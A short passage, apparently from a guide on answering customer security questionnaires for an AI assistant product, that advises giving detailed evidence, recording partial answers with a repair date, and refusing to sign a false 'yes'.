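Detail can also help a sale when the buyer has competent security staff. *NIST 800-53v5*, a copy of NIST's control catalogue, says that relying on another organisation's assessment can save time, and that whether to accept the results depends partly on how detailed the supporting evidence is. If the seller provides the version, conditions and counts, the buyer may not need to run its own test, whereas "Yes, see attached" will probably lead to more questions.

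If the form allows only "yes" or "no" and the true answer is "partly", the seller should ask the buyer how to record it and keep the reply. Some buyers will accept a "no" with a repair date, especially if the seller limits the risk in the meantime. For example, the assistant's seller could offer to switch off the address-change tool until it has tested version 2.4. If the buyer insists on an unqualified "yes" that isn't true, the seller has to refuse and risk losing the sale. If it signs the false answer, the buyer can use it as evidence against the seller after a fraudulent refund.
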